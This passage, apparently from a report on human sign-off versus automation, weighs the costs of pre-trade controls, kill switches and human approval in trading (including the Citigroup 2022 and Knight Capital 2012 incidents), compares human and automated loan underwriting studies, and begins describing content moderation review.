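The firms that relied on naked access lost money. One commenter told the SEC that the extra delay would make some small trading firms' programs useless. The SEC accepted that the rule might limit some small firms' trading, reduce competition among brokers and raise some customers' costs, but judged that the benefits justified these effects. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quotes the head of an automated trading firm who feared a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded quickly and their customers slowly.

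Much of what these firms lost was a gain to somebody else. When a fast trader buys at an old price and makes £2, the firm that posted the price loses £2. If a delay makes the fast trader miss the trade, the delay costs it £2, but the other firm keeps that £2 and the market as a whole loses nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated races to trade at old prices would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

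A firm deciding whether to keep a decision point, however, has to consider its own loss, which depends heavily on what its rivals do. The London figures allow a rough estimate. The most successful firm won about 21% of FTSE 100 races, and the same share of the £60 million a year at stake in the UK would be about £12.6 million. If that firm alone added a check that took 46 microseconds, the median winning margin, it would lose about half of the races it used to win, and about £6 million a year. It would lose almost nothing if every firm added the same delay.

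That £6 million is a competitive penalty in the sense used here, and it is far more than the $92,000 a year that the SEC estimates for compliance. The calculation assumes that all races are worth the same and that the leading firm's margins are typical, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. A check of two or three microseconds would cost the firm far less, because it would change the outcome of only the closest races.

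The broker Wedbush Securities made the same point when it urged the SEC to apply certain checks to all orders, so that firms using them would no longer be at a speed disadvantage. In practice, checks that apply to everyone still affect firms unequally. Some brokers have faster equipment than others, and a fixed cost of $92,000 is 9% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million a year but less than 0.01% for one that takes in $1 billion.

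### Why a person cannot approve each order

Even if a person needs only 0.2 seconds to react to a signal and press a button, without considering whether the order makes sense, that delay is 20,000 to 40,000 times the most common winning margin of 5 to 10 microseconds. The table compares several delays with a lead of 10 microseconds.

| Delay | Length | Compared with a 10-microsecond lead |
|---|---|---|
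| Automatic check on a specialised chip (firms' claim) | under 0.5 microseconds | less than a twentieth |
| Large broker's automatic check around 2010 (firms' claim) | 2–3 microseconds | about a quarter |
| Fastest machine reaction in the London data | 29 microseconds | 3 times |
| Typical connection through a broker before the rule | 4–8 milliseconds | 400–800 times |
| Human reaction (assumed) | 0.2 seconds | 20,000 times |

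The comparison also holds for races with wider margins. The longest margin Aquilina and colleagues allowed in their main analysis, 500 microseconds, is 400 times shorter than the human reaction, and the three milliseconds allowed in their loosest test is still more than 60 times shorter. A firm that required a person to approve each order before it was sent would lose essentially every race, however many reviewers it hired, because adding reviewers shortens the queue but not each person's reaction time.

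Requiring human approval at every firm wouldn't solve the problem the way requiring automatic checks did. A check that adds the same three microseconds to every order leaves the orders in the same sequence. But people's reaction times vary from moment to moment, and a variation of a hundredth of a second is 1,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond lead, so the winner would depend mostly on which reviewer happened to press the button first. Firms posting offers would also need approval to replace them, so old prices would stay on the market much longer.

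Humans can still approve trading decisions that aren't races. About 78% of FTSE 100 volume in the London data fell outside races, although that drops to 56% if races can last up to three milliseconds. A pension fund that wants to buy £50 million of shares over a day can have a manager approve the purchase in the morning, before a program splits it into thousands of small orders. If the manager takes ten minutes to approve it, the price may move a little in either direction, but the fund doesn't lose a race.

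## Warnings, hard limits and kill switches when trading goes wrong

A person who approves a large trade before a program splits it into small orders can approve the wrong trade. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Ten years earlier, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Trading firms use warnings, hard limits and kill switches against such accidents, and a different person makes the decision in each case.

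A *soft block* is a warning that the trader can override. The order waits for the trader's click, so this is a blocking approval, but the reviewer is the same person who entered the order. A *hard block* is a preset limit. The *Final Notice* (2024) on the Citigroup case, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines it as one that individual traders cannot override. Whoever set the limit made the decision to block the order, perhaps years earlier. A *kill switch* cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. Unless it trips automatically, somebody has to decide to use it while the problem is happening.

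### A $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a client asked Citigroup to sell contracts tied to a world share index. A trader at the bank wanted to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The order system had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created sell orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

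A data feed had also failed that morning. The system used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and reading the whole list meant scrolling through 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts 65 hard blocks among the warnings; the rest were soft. A soft block on baskets above $100 million did trigger, but its message was at the bottom of the list and gave no value because of the failed feed. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

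| Control | Who decided | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on the size of each share order | People who had set the limits earlier | $248 billion |
| Warning list and confirmation box | The trader who had made the mistake | Nothing |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | Software | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | People who had set the limits earlier | $163 billion |
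| Cancellation at 09:10 | The trader, after noticing a wrong position | Most of the remaining $25 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The total would probably have been much higher if the trading algorithm had not been spreading the sale over the whole day. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million.

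Citigroup also had people watching its trading. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and another desk had taken over at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds but didn't pass them on. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

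### Why the hard limits worked better

The warnings left the decision to one person, who already believed the order was correct. They also came in a form that traders were used to dismissing. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits, which turned out to be important, and explained that traders saw it often. Users of AI agents develop the same habit with approval prompts.

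A hard limit can catch enormous mistakes without blocking many good orders. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket from 2013. In 2022 it was $4 billion, about 70 times the sale the London trader intended but less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped every order in the basket, and Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident. A $4 billion limit would not have caught a mistake of $580 million. A warning is more useful for orders of that size, which may be either errors or real client requests.

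We can't tell from one accident how often warnings work, because when a trader reads a warning and corrects the order, there is no accident for a regulator to investigate. Citigroup could have tracked how often traders overrode warnings, but its internal auditors found in 2020 that managers weren't monitoring this, according to the PRA.

Hard limits also fail. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% when the pandemic began in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. In May 2021, a software fault that had disabled a check for duplicate orders let the bank's systems generate more than a million orders in one share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before the bank did.

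A hard limit also depends on controls over who can change or lift it. Over 14 months, Citigroup's derivatives traders changed a size limit in another system about 985 times without the required approval, though only 31 of the changes raised it. The SEC found that in August 2013, automatic circuit breakers at Goldman Sachs cut off outgoing options orders because there were too many messages, and an employee lifted several of the breakers. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders in the incident.

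### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a new type of customer order activated this code. It no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

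Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving these servers with the orders coming in, and no automatic limit on its total exposure. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately. However, a limit that low might also have interrupted normal trading.

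Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up, but it was in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. Their monitoring screen also didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

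Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the servers kept trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to make the same error. Disconnecting the servers would have stopped the losses before anyone understood the fault. But it would also have cut off a system that handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, which may have made people reluctant.

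### What a kill switch costs

The EU's MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a kill switch and several preset limits for automated trading firms. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) estimates that a firm with some controls already in place would pay $79,680 once to upgrade them, or $33.5 million across 420 firms. The cost per firm covers 320 hours each for a manager, an analyst, a tester and a developer. The estimate doesn't price the kill switch separately.

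The CFTC expected no extra yearly cost to maintain the upgrades. It estimated that monitoring would cost $196,560 for a firm that had none, enough for one full-time employee and most of another, and that developing and testing trading programs to the proposed standard would cost up to $349,865. The CFTC thought most firms already met these standards. All 26 firms that responded to an industry survey it cites had limits on order size.

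These figures cover the cost of having the controls, but not the business lost when the controls stop trading by mistake. The CFTC warned that a kill switch triggered at the wrong time could block legitimate trades that reduce a firm's risk, but it gave no figure. No one appears to have published measurements of how often false triggers happen or what they cost. The Australian regulator ASIC asked firms about the costs and benefits of its proposed trading rules, which included a kill switch, and received "limited feedback". It decided in 2012 to require the kill switch.

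According to Citigroup's accounts, the London business involved in the 2022 accident had revenue of £242 million in 2021, or roughly £114,000 for each hour the market was open. If a false alarm halted it for an hour and none of the lost business came back, it would lose about as much as Knight lost in one second.

The larger danger is being unable to trade out of a risky position. Suppose a firm has just bought $1 billion of shares from a client and is selling index contracts to protect itself against a fall in prices. If a false alarm cancels those sales and the market falls by 1%, the firm loses $10 million. It would gain $10 million if the market rose by 1%, so the average cost may be small, but the firm was selling the contracts to avoid that risk.

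### Yearly costs against rare losses

A control pays for itself if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of an accident, *L* is the loss from that accident, and *C* is the control's yearly cost, including good orders that it blocks. The table shows how often the accident would have to happen without the control for the two sides to be equal, assuming that the control always works and blocks no good orders.

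| Yearly cost of controls | Loss of $48 million (Citigroup, before fines) | Loss of $460 million (Knight) |
|---|---|---|
| $92,000 (SEC estimate) | Once in 520 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| $289,000 (the same plus the CFTC's monitoring staff) | Once in 170 years | Once in 1,600 years |
| $2 million (one firm's claim in 2010) | Once in 24 years | Once in 230 years |

By this measure, controls look cheap for a firm that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The case for them is weaker for a small broker, which has less capital to lose. Some precautions cost almost nothing. The SEC believed that Knight could have prevented its accident by having a second technician check the installation, and the CFTC values a developer's time at $75 an hour.

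The rate of such accidents without controls is unknown. If Knight's were the only loss of its size among 500 brokers in the 15 years since the SEC's rule on pre-trade checks took effect, the rate would be one per 7,500 years of a broker's business, lower than any in the table. But most of those brokers had controls, so the rate without them is presumably higher, and this count leaves out smaller accidents. The CFTC said that it couldn't fully quantify the benefits of its proposal. Paying for controls also doesn't guarantee that they work. The SEC's rule already applied to Knight, whose managers believed they were complying.

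The delay a check adds can change whether it is worth its cost. If that delay costs a leading firm about £6 million a year in lost races, as in the London estimate, the check would have to prevent a loss the size of Knight's about once every 60 years to break even. Like the SEC before it, the CFTC feared a "race to the bottom" in which firms gave up effective controls to save money or trade faster.

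A firm that takes this risk will usually look well run, because it reports lower costs than its careful rivals every year. If the chance of an accident is one in 500 each year, a firm without controls has a 98% chance of getting through ten years without one. Citigroup's London desk went nine years without the basket limit used in New York, and the FCA put the relevant revenue over that time at £480.8 million. The missing limit seemed to cost nothing for years, but the trading loss and fines then came to roughly £100 million, about a fifth of that revenue.

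Small accidents could serve as warnings, but firms may treat them as isolated faults. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a desk accidentally used test data in live trading. At the SEC's estimated cost, that money would have paid for about 80 years of controls. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Other investors also bear part of the damage. During Knight's accident, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

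## Human and automated decisions on loan applications

Lenders have far more time to decide than trading firms do. A car buyer will usually wait a few minutes for an answer and a home buyer several weeks, so a person can decide every application. Some lenders still work this way, while others have fully automated the decision. Since both kinds of lender make similar loans, researchers can compare the profits from human and automated decisions. A few studies also measure what a person adds to a machine's recommendation.

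### From application to offer

Most American car loans start at the dealer. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the usual steps. The dealer's finance agent sends several lenders an application with the buyer's income, housing costs and details of the car. Each lender gets a credit report, which normally includes a FICO score (the standard American credit score), and calculates a score of its own. Software then applies the lender's rules to these scores, the buyer's debts, and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. It approves applications with clean records and rejects clearly risky ones.

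Applications that fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or that contain inconsistent data, may go to a credit analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's result and judges the application separately, using the lender's guidelines. If an address doesn't match a Social Security number, the analyst can call the car dealer. The analyst may also notice that a stated income is implausible for the applicant's job, or that a low score comes from an old bankruptcy and the applicant's finances are now sound. The analyst rejects the application, approves it, or approves it on conditions such as a co-signer, a larger down payment or a cheaper car. The dealer receives the decision electronically.

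Only referred applications have to wait for an analyst's approval. A fully automated lender has no analysts, so the software's decision is final unless the law lets a refused applicant ask for human review. At the Zhejiang lender, every application goes to a loan officer, who sees the AI's recommended terms and can change them.

Car lenders differ widely in how much they automate. Khoei found that Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, Nissan's lending arm approved more than half of its loans manually, and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. If human underwriting put lenders at a large competitive disadvantage, Nissan would presumably have automated more or lost business. But five years may be too short to tell, and a carmaker's lending arm exists partly to sell cars, so it may accept lower profits on its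 loans.

### How much time automation saves

The best data on speed come from mortgages, which take much longer than car loans. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) compared traditional lenders with technology-based lenders, which let borrowers complete the whole application online. The technology-based lenders' software can collect bank statements and tax returns directly and check them against employment and property records. One of these lenders, Rocket Mortgage, could approve an online application in as little as eight minutes, although the borrower would still wait weeks for the money.

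Fuster and colleagues examined records of nearly all American mortgages from 2010 to 2016 and found that technology-based lenders took about 10 days (20%) less than other lenders to get from application to closing. The difference was 9.2 days for home purchases and 14.6 for refinancing. The faster lenders didn't seem to be careless, since their default rate on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest part of the market, was about 25% lower than that of traditional lenders after adjusting for loan characteristics.

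The technology-based lenders also employed underwriters, so these 10 days are not the time that human sign-off adds. They saved time by collecting documents electronically and by putting their underwriters in central offices, where each could specialise. A traditional lender could do both and still have a person approve every loan.

The gap grew when lenders were busy. A doubling of applications nationwide added 13.5 days at traditional lenders but only 7.5 at technology-based ones. The queueing formulas would predict this if the traditional lenders' staff had less spare capacity. The technology-based lenders also refused fewer applicants in busy periods, relative to their rivals, so they weren't staying fast by turning people away.

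A study of mortgage lending in the 1990s comes closer to isolating the decision itself. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, both released automated underwriting systems in 1995. Fannie Mae's early version applied the same rules that underwriters had applied by hand. In a 2024 draft of the study, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the system's first users with similar lenders and found that automation saved up to a week. The revised version, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025), puts the average saving from automated underwriting at about four days, with a larger saving on refused applications. Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems but still had underwriters examine the ones it didn't accept.

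Freddie Mac's system also changed the lending rules, using statistics on past defaults and putting less weight on how much of a borrower's income went to debt payments. Lenders that adopted it made about 10% more loans that were large relative to income, and house prices rose faster where those lenders had a larger market share. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that automation mattered mainly because of these new rules, rather than its speed. A lender that removes its underwriters will often change its lending standards at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of removing them.

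Automatic rules can also be too strict. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied a major automated mortgage system that had restricted some applicants because declining data quality made its risk estimates less accurate. When the system dropped the restrictions, more people got mortgages and credit risk didn't noticeably rise, so the restrictions had been causing false vetoes.

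The number of applicants a slow decision drives away is harder to find out. Upstart, an American company that uses AI to evaluate borrowers, publishes a conversion rate, roughly the share of applicants who end up with a loan. It changed the definition in late 2025 and recalculated its earlier figures, so the rates it published before then aren't comparable with the new ones. The shareholder letter in Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* describes rapidly improving conversion over the last few years, but the company was also making large improvements to its AI during that time. More applicants may have accepted because of better offers rather than faster decisions.

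### A randomised test of underwriters against a formula

The car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues took place at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. Each application had an equal chance of going to a human underwriter or to the automated system. The applications came from 4,000 dealerships and led to roughly 140,000 loans.

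The machine was fairly simple by current standards. Jansen and colleagues explain that it put the borrower's risk factors into an equation estimated with a regression, a standard statistical method. The underwriters used written guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, so two borrowers in the same tier got the same rate even if one was noticeably riskier.

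| Outcome | Human underwriters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the amount lent | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that defaulted | about 24% | about 22% |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% |

The difference in profit is 2.7 percentage points, or 10.2% of what the underwriters earned. The machine's loans were also 6.8% less likely to default. About 41% of the loans were still running when the study ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the remaining payments with a model based on more than 15 years of the lender's data. This probably didn't distort the result much, because the machine's advantage was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study.

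Part of the gain came from charging higher interest rates. On a five-year loan of $10,000, the machine's higher rate would bring in about $145 more if the borrower made every payment, while the total gain was $270. Many borrowers default or repay early, so higher rates probably account for less than half of the gain. The rest presumably came from fewer defaults and from recovering more money after defaults.

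The profit figures exclude the underwriters' pay, which averaged $41 per contract. Including it would raise the machine's advantage on a $10,000 loan from $270 to $311. The $270 in profit lost through the underwriters' decisions is more than six times their pay, so an estimate based only on wages would have missed most of the cost of human review.

**Why the underwriters did worse**

Some of the gap came from an *agency conflict*, which arises when employees' interests differ from their employer's. The underwriters bid against other lenders for each loan and earned money when they won. They also received quarterly pay based on how their loans performed, but this apparently didn't remove the temptation to offer overly generous terms.

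Jansen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in loans near a cutoff set by the lender. High-risk borrowers needed special approval and paid a higher interest rate if their loan was more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower therefore had a reason to keep the loan just under 125% and offer a competitive rate. Human-approved loans bunched just below the cutoff. Borrowers there had lower credit scores and more debt, yet the underwriters charged them lower rates than the machine did. The machine's profit advantage on these loans was 27.9%, nearly three times its overall advantage, and after three years its loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower.

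The underwriters also struggled with complex loans. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off a statistical forecast of default was likely to be. People and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but as risk and complexity increased, human-approved loans became much less profitable than machine-approved ones. The machine's advantage was 1.9 percentage points among the quarter of borrowers with the highest credit scores and 4.1 points among the quarter with the lowest. It was 1.3 points for borrowers with the least debt relative to income and 3.6 points for those with the most.

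People at this lender did worst on the hard cases, which counts against the common proposal to automate the easy cases and give the hard ones to people. But loans can be hard for different reasons. If the file contains many interacting risk factors, a formula will probably handle it better, but if important information is missing, a person may be able to find it.

**What the experiment leaves open**

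Sasha Indarte of Wharton, who discussed the study by Jansen and colleagues at a conference in 2021, questioned whether the results on complex loans showed that underwriters lacked ability. Complex loans may also be easier for underwriters to manipulate, in which case better incentives might close some of the gap. Indarte also wanted more evidence that the lender had assigned applications randomly, since the data covered only the loans it made.

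The 10.2% advantage is in profit per dollar lent. The machine charged higher rates in a market where lenders bid against each other, and if it won fewer loans as a result, its advantage in total profit would be smaller than 10.2%.

Indarte also asked whether competition would reduce the gain if many lenders automated. They might price loans similarly and undercut one another until borrowers received most of the benefit. The lenders that had automated would then earn little more than before, but a lender that still relied on underwriters would probably earn less, because it would have to match its rivals' prices while having more defaults.

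Indarte wondered whether algorithms would do worse in small-business lending, where a conversation with the owner can reveal things that aren't in the data. Liu (2022), whose study Chen and colleagues summarise, found that a machine-learning model also beat loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender. The officers used less of the available data and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

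Both studies compare human decisions with machine decisions. An underwriter who could see the machine's decision and overrule it only occasionally would presumably lose less than 10.2%, and might even do better than the machine.

### Adding a person to the model's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment that let some lenders adjust a machine's credit score. The lenders were offering trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra discretion reduced credit risk on average, especially for private customers without social media accounts, about whom a model is likely to have the least information. But trade credit is short-term and has no explicit interest rate, so the result may not carry over to ordinary loans.

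The −0.5% average effect at the Zhejiang lender came from an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study. In the April 2026 revision, they find that officers instead raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent. Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's. Officers still reduced profit on about 43% of the 18,490 loans in the sample, sometimes by a large amount.

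Officers made more money mainly by lending more. They approved an average credit line of about 162,000 yuan, 27% more than the AI recommended, at a lower interest rate and for about eight months longer. They rarely refused anyone the AI had accepted, so human review at this company mostly reversed the AI's mistaken rejections.

**How firm the gain is**

Whether the average effect is positive or negative depends on what the company would have done with the money if it had followed the AI. The AI recommended refusing 61% of these loans, and Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent that money to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. On that assumption, the AI's loans would have earned an average rate of 16.39%.

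The paper also reports an average rate of 18.15% for the AI, based on the terms it suggested for every loan, including those it recommended refusing. If profit rises in proportion to the interest rate, the AI's average profit would be about 13,400 yuan, slightly more than the officers'. This calculation is rough, but it shows how easily the result can reverse.

The officers look much more valuable on the assumption that the company was short of borrowers rather than money to lend. Competition had pushed it to look for growth among a broader set of small businesses. If it had money to spare and couldn't find other borrowers, following the AI would have earned it nothing on the 61% the AI refused, and the officers' contribution would be far larger than 0.2%.

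Chen and colleagues also assume that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under either set of terms. This may overstate the officers' performance, since a smaller loan is easier to repay. However, the company rarely loses principal, because it pursues debtors aggressively and China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy.

The profit figures leave out the officers' pay, but on the published averages this hardly matters. The officers' gain of 1,044 yuan per loan would cover a half-hour meeting as long as an officer cost less than about 2,000 yuan an hour. Lost customers could matter more, because the gain would disappear if the wait for a meeting drove away 8% of borrowers and the company couldn't replace them.

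**When officers add profit**

Chen and colleagues read the reasons officers had to record for each decision and looked for conditions that were associated with better or worse results. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was when each condition applied, compared with other loans.

| Condition | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (percentage points of the amount lent) |
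|---|---|---|
| Notes mention that the borrower's family will help | 13% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |
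| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |

The helpful conditions all involve *soft information*, facts that are hard to put into a database. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another learned that a borrower's debts had risen to pay for a house renovation that was now finished. None of these facts were among the AI's more than 20,000 variables.

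The harmful ones show agency conflicts, tiredness and misplaced confidence. Officers were more generous to people from their own province. They also did worse on borrowers with several loans, even though a tag on their screens marked such cases. These borrowers have complicated finances, and the AI is well equipped to assess them. One officer told Chen and colleagues that, after more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model."

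These differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.2%. The table's figures imply that officers added roughly 0.8% on borrowers with no other loans and lost about 0.7% on the others. If they had accepted the AI's terms for borrowers with loans elsewhere, their average gain would have more than doubled, to nearly 0.5%.

The company caused some of the damage itself by putting up a large screen that showed how many loans each officer had approved, to create pressure among them. Officers who were behind lost an estimated 0.2% on the loans they approved, while the others gained 0.5%. The company assigns applications to officers at random, so worse applicants are unlikely to explain the difference.

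In July 2024, the company began to base officers' evaluations equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted. Afterwards, soft information added more to profit, and the harm from hometown ties and remote locations faded. But officers also became more inclined to ignore the AI where it was strong, and the effects of tiredness appeared only after the change. Making reviewers responsible for bad outcomes can encourage them to look harder, but also to trust themselves too much.

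### Human underwriters in an economic shock

A model trained on past borrowers may fail when conditions change suddenly. Khoei tested this using lenders' SEC filings on car loans made between 2018 and 2022, before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The filings record whether a person or a machine approved each loan.

The first test uses a quirk in how the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen assigned applications. At Nissan, the probability of an automated decision was 16 percentage points higher just above a credit score of 720 than just below it. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are almost identical, so comparing borrowers on either side of the line works somewhat like a randomised experiment.

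Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human-approved loans. This fits the car-loan experiment, in which the machine's advantage was smallest among borrowers with high credit scores. After the pandemic began, automated loans became, relative to human-approved ones, 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

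The direction of the second result is more believable than its size, which is hard to accept when only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. The method scales up a small difference in defaults at the cutoff to estimate the effect of moving from no automation to full automation, and this scales up any error too. The estimate also applies only to borrowers whose treatment depended on being just above or below the cutoff.

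Khoei's second test compares fully automated lenders with lenders that used both people and machines. After the pandemic began, defaults within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or small down payments. The 2.6-point figure is more plausible, given an average default rate of 4.7% across these lenders, but the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to underwriting.

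Human underwriters seem to have become more cautious. Compared with automated loans, their loans became smaller and shorter, and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that underwriters realised that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data don't include the underwriters' reasoning.

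The gap in defaults narrowed in later years, probably because lenders had updated their models with data from the pandemic. Human reviewers' advantage in a shock may therefore last only until lenders retrain their models. Retraining takes longer in lending than in systems that get immediate feedback, because loans take months or years to go bad.

Lenders also couldn't add people quickly when they needed them. Those with both human and automated underwriting moved only 2.6% of their loans from machines to people, because existing staff were busy and new underwriters take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had nobody to move loans to, and some stopped lending. Khoei cites Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), who found that online small-business lenders sharply reduced or halted their lending in March 2020 because their models had become unreliable.

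Borrowers may have paid much of the cost of the extra defaults. If a lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, a 2.6-point rise in defaults would cost it around $320 on an average loan of about $31,000. Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, which would bring in up to $390 over the full term of such a loan. A lender that can pass on the cost of its model's mistakes has less reason to pay people to prevent them.

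### When a sign-off pays for itself

A half-hour meeting costs about the same for a large loan as for a small one. If officers earn the company an extra 0.2% of the amount lent, that is about 320 yuan on a loan of 160,000 yuan but only 20 yuan on a loan of 10,000. The smaller gain would hardly cover the officer's time, even if no borrower minded waiting. This may be why fully automated approval suits small consumer loans.

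For larger loans, the value of human review depends mainly on whether the reviewer learns anything that isn't in the model's data. The Zhejiang officers, who talk to the borrower, do better when they record new facts than when they go back over documents the AI has already processed. In the German savings-bank experiment, bankers with the final say over an AI's assessments did not improve on its accuracy. Asking a person to look again at the same data is probably the least useful form of sign-off, though it may be the easiest to add.

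Incentives can outweigh either advantage. A reviewer paid for each approval has a reason to approve bad loans. A firm that pays reviewers this way may conclude that human judgement is worthless when the pay scheme is at fault. The car lender might have reduced its losses around the 125% cutoff by changing how it paid underwriters, without removing them.

Keeping underwriters in case of a future shock is a form of insurance. At $41 a loan, having people review every loan would cost a lender about as much over eight normal years as the extra defaults would in one bad year, assuming the lender couldn't raise its interest rates. The review would pay for itself if such shocks came more often than about once every eight years and the underwriters did no harm in between. Khoei's results suggest that underwriters do little harm when they review borrowers with good credit, but the car-loan experiment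 suggests that with risky borrowers they could lose the lender far more in normal years than they would save it in a bad one.

Most of this evidence concerns older AI. The Zhejiang model uses gradient boosting, a method that combines many simple decision trees, and doesn't interview borrowers. A current language model could ask a borrower about a lawsuit or a family's willingness to help, and pass the answers to the lending model. If borrowers answered the language model as openly as they answer a loan officer, much of the officers' measured advantage would disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not hold as AI improves.

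## Human review of online content

A lender can hold the money until a loan officer has decided, but social media platforms usually publish a post at once, and a person looks at it only if software or another user has flagged it. Human review therefore rarely keeps people waiting to post. When it is slow, it hurts the people who see a harmful post before a reviewer gets to it.

### From upload to appeal

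When someone uploads a video, software scores how likely it is to break the platform's rules. If the score is very high, the software removes the video, sometimes before anyone has watched it. If the score is low, the video stays up. If the score is in between, the software sends the video to a *moderator*, a person who reviews posts for the platform. People choose the cut-off scores in advance. Users can also report a published video, which triggers another check by software or a moderator.

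Normally, only the automatic check blocks a video's publication. A moderator usually reviews the video after the fact, once it is online, comparing it with the platform's rules and sometimes with national law. The moderator then removes it, blocks it in certain countries or leaves it alone. If the platform requires a person to confirm each removal, the review is also a blocking approval for the removal, because the video stays up until a moderator is free.

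The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users whose posts are removed a right to challenge the decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A successful appeal can restore a post, but it can't recover the audience the post lost while it was down.

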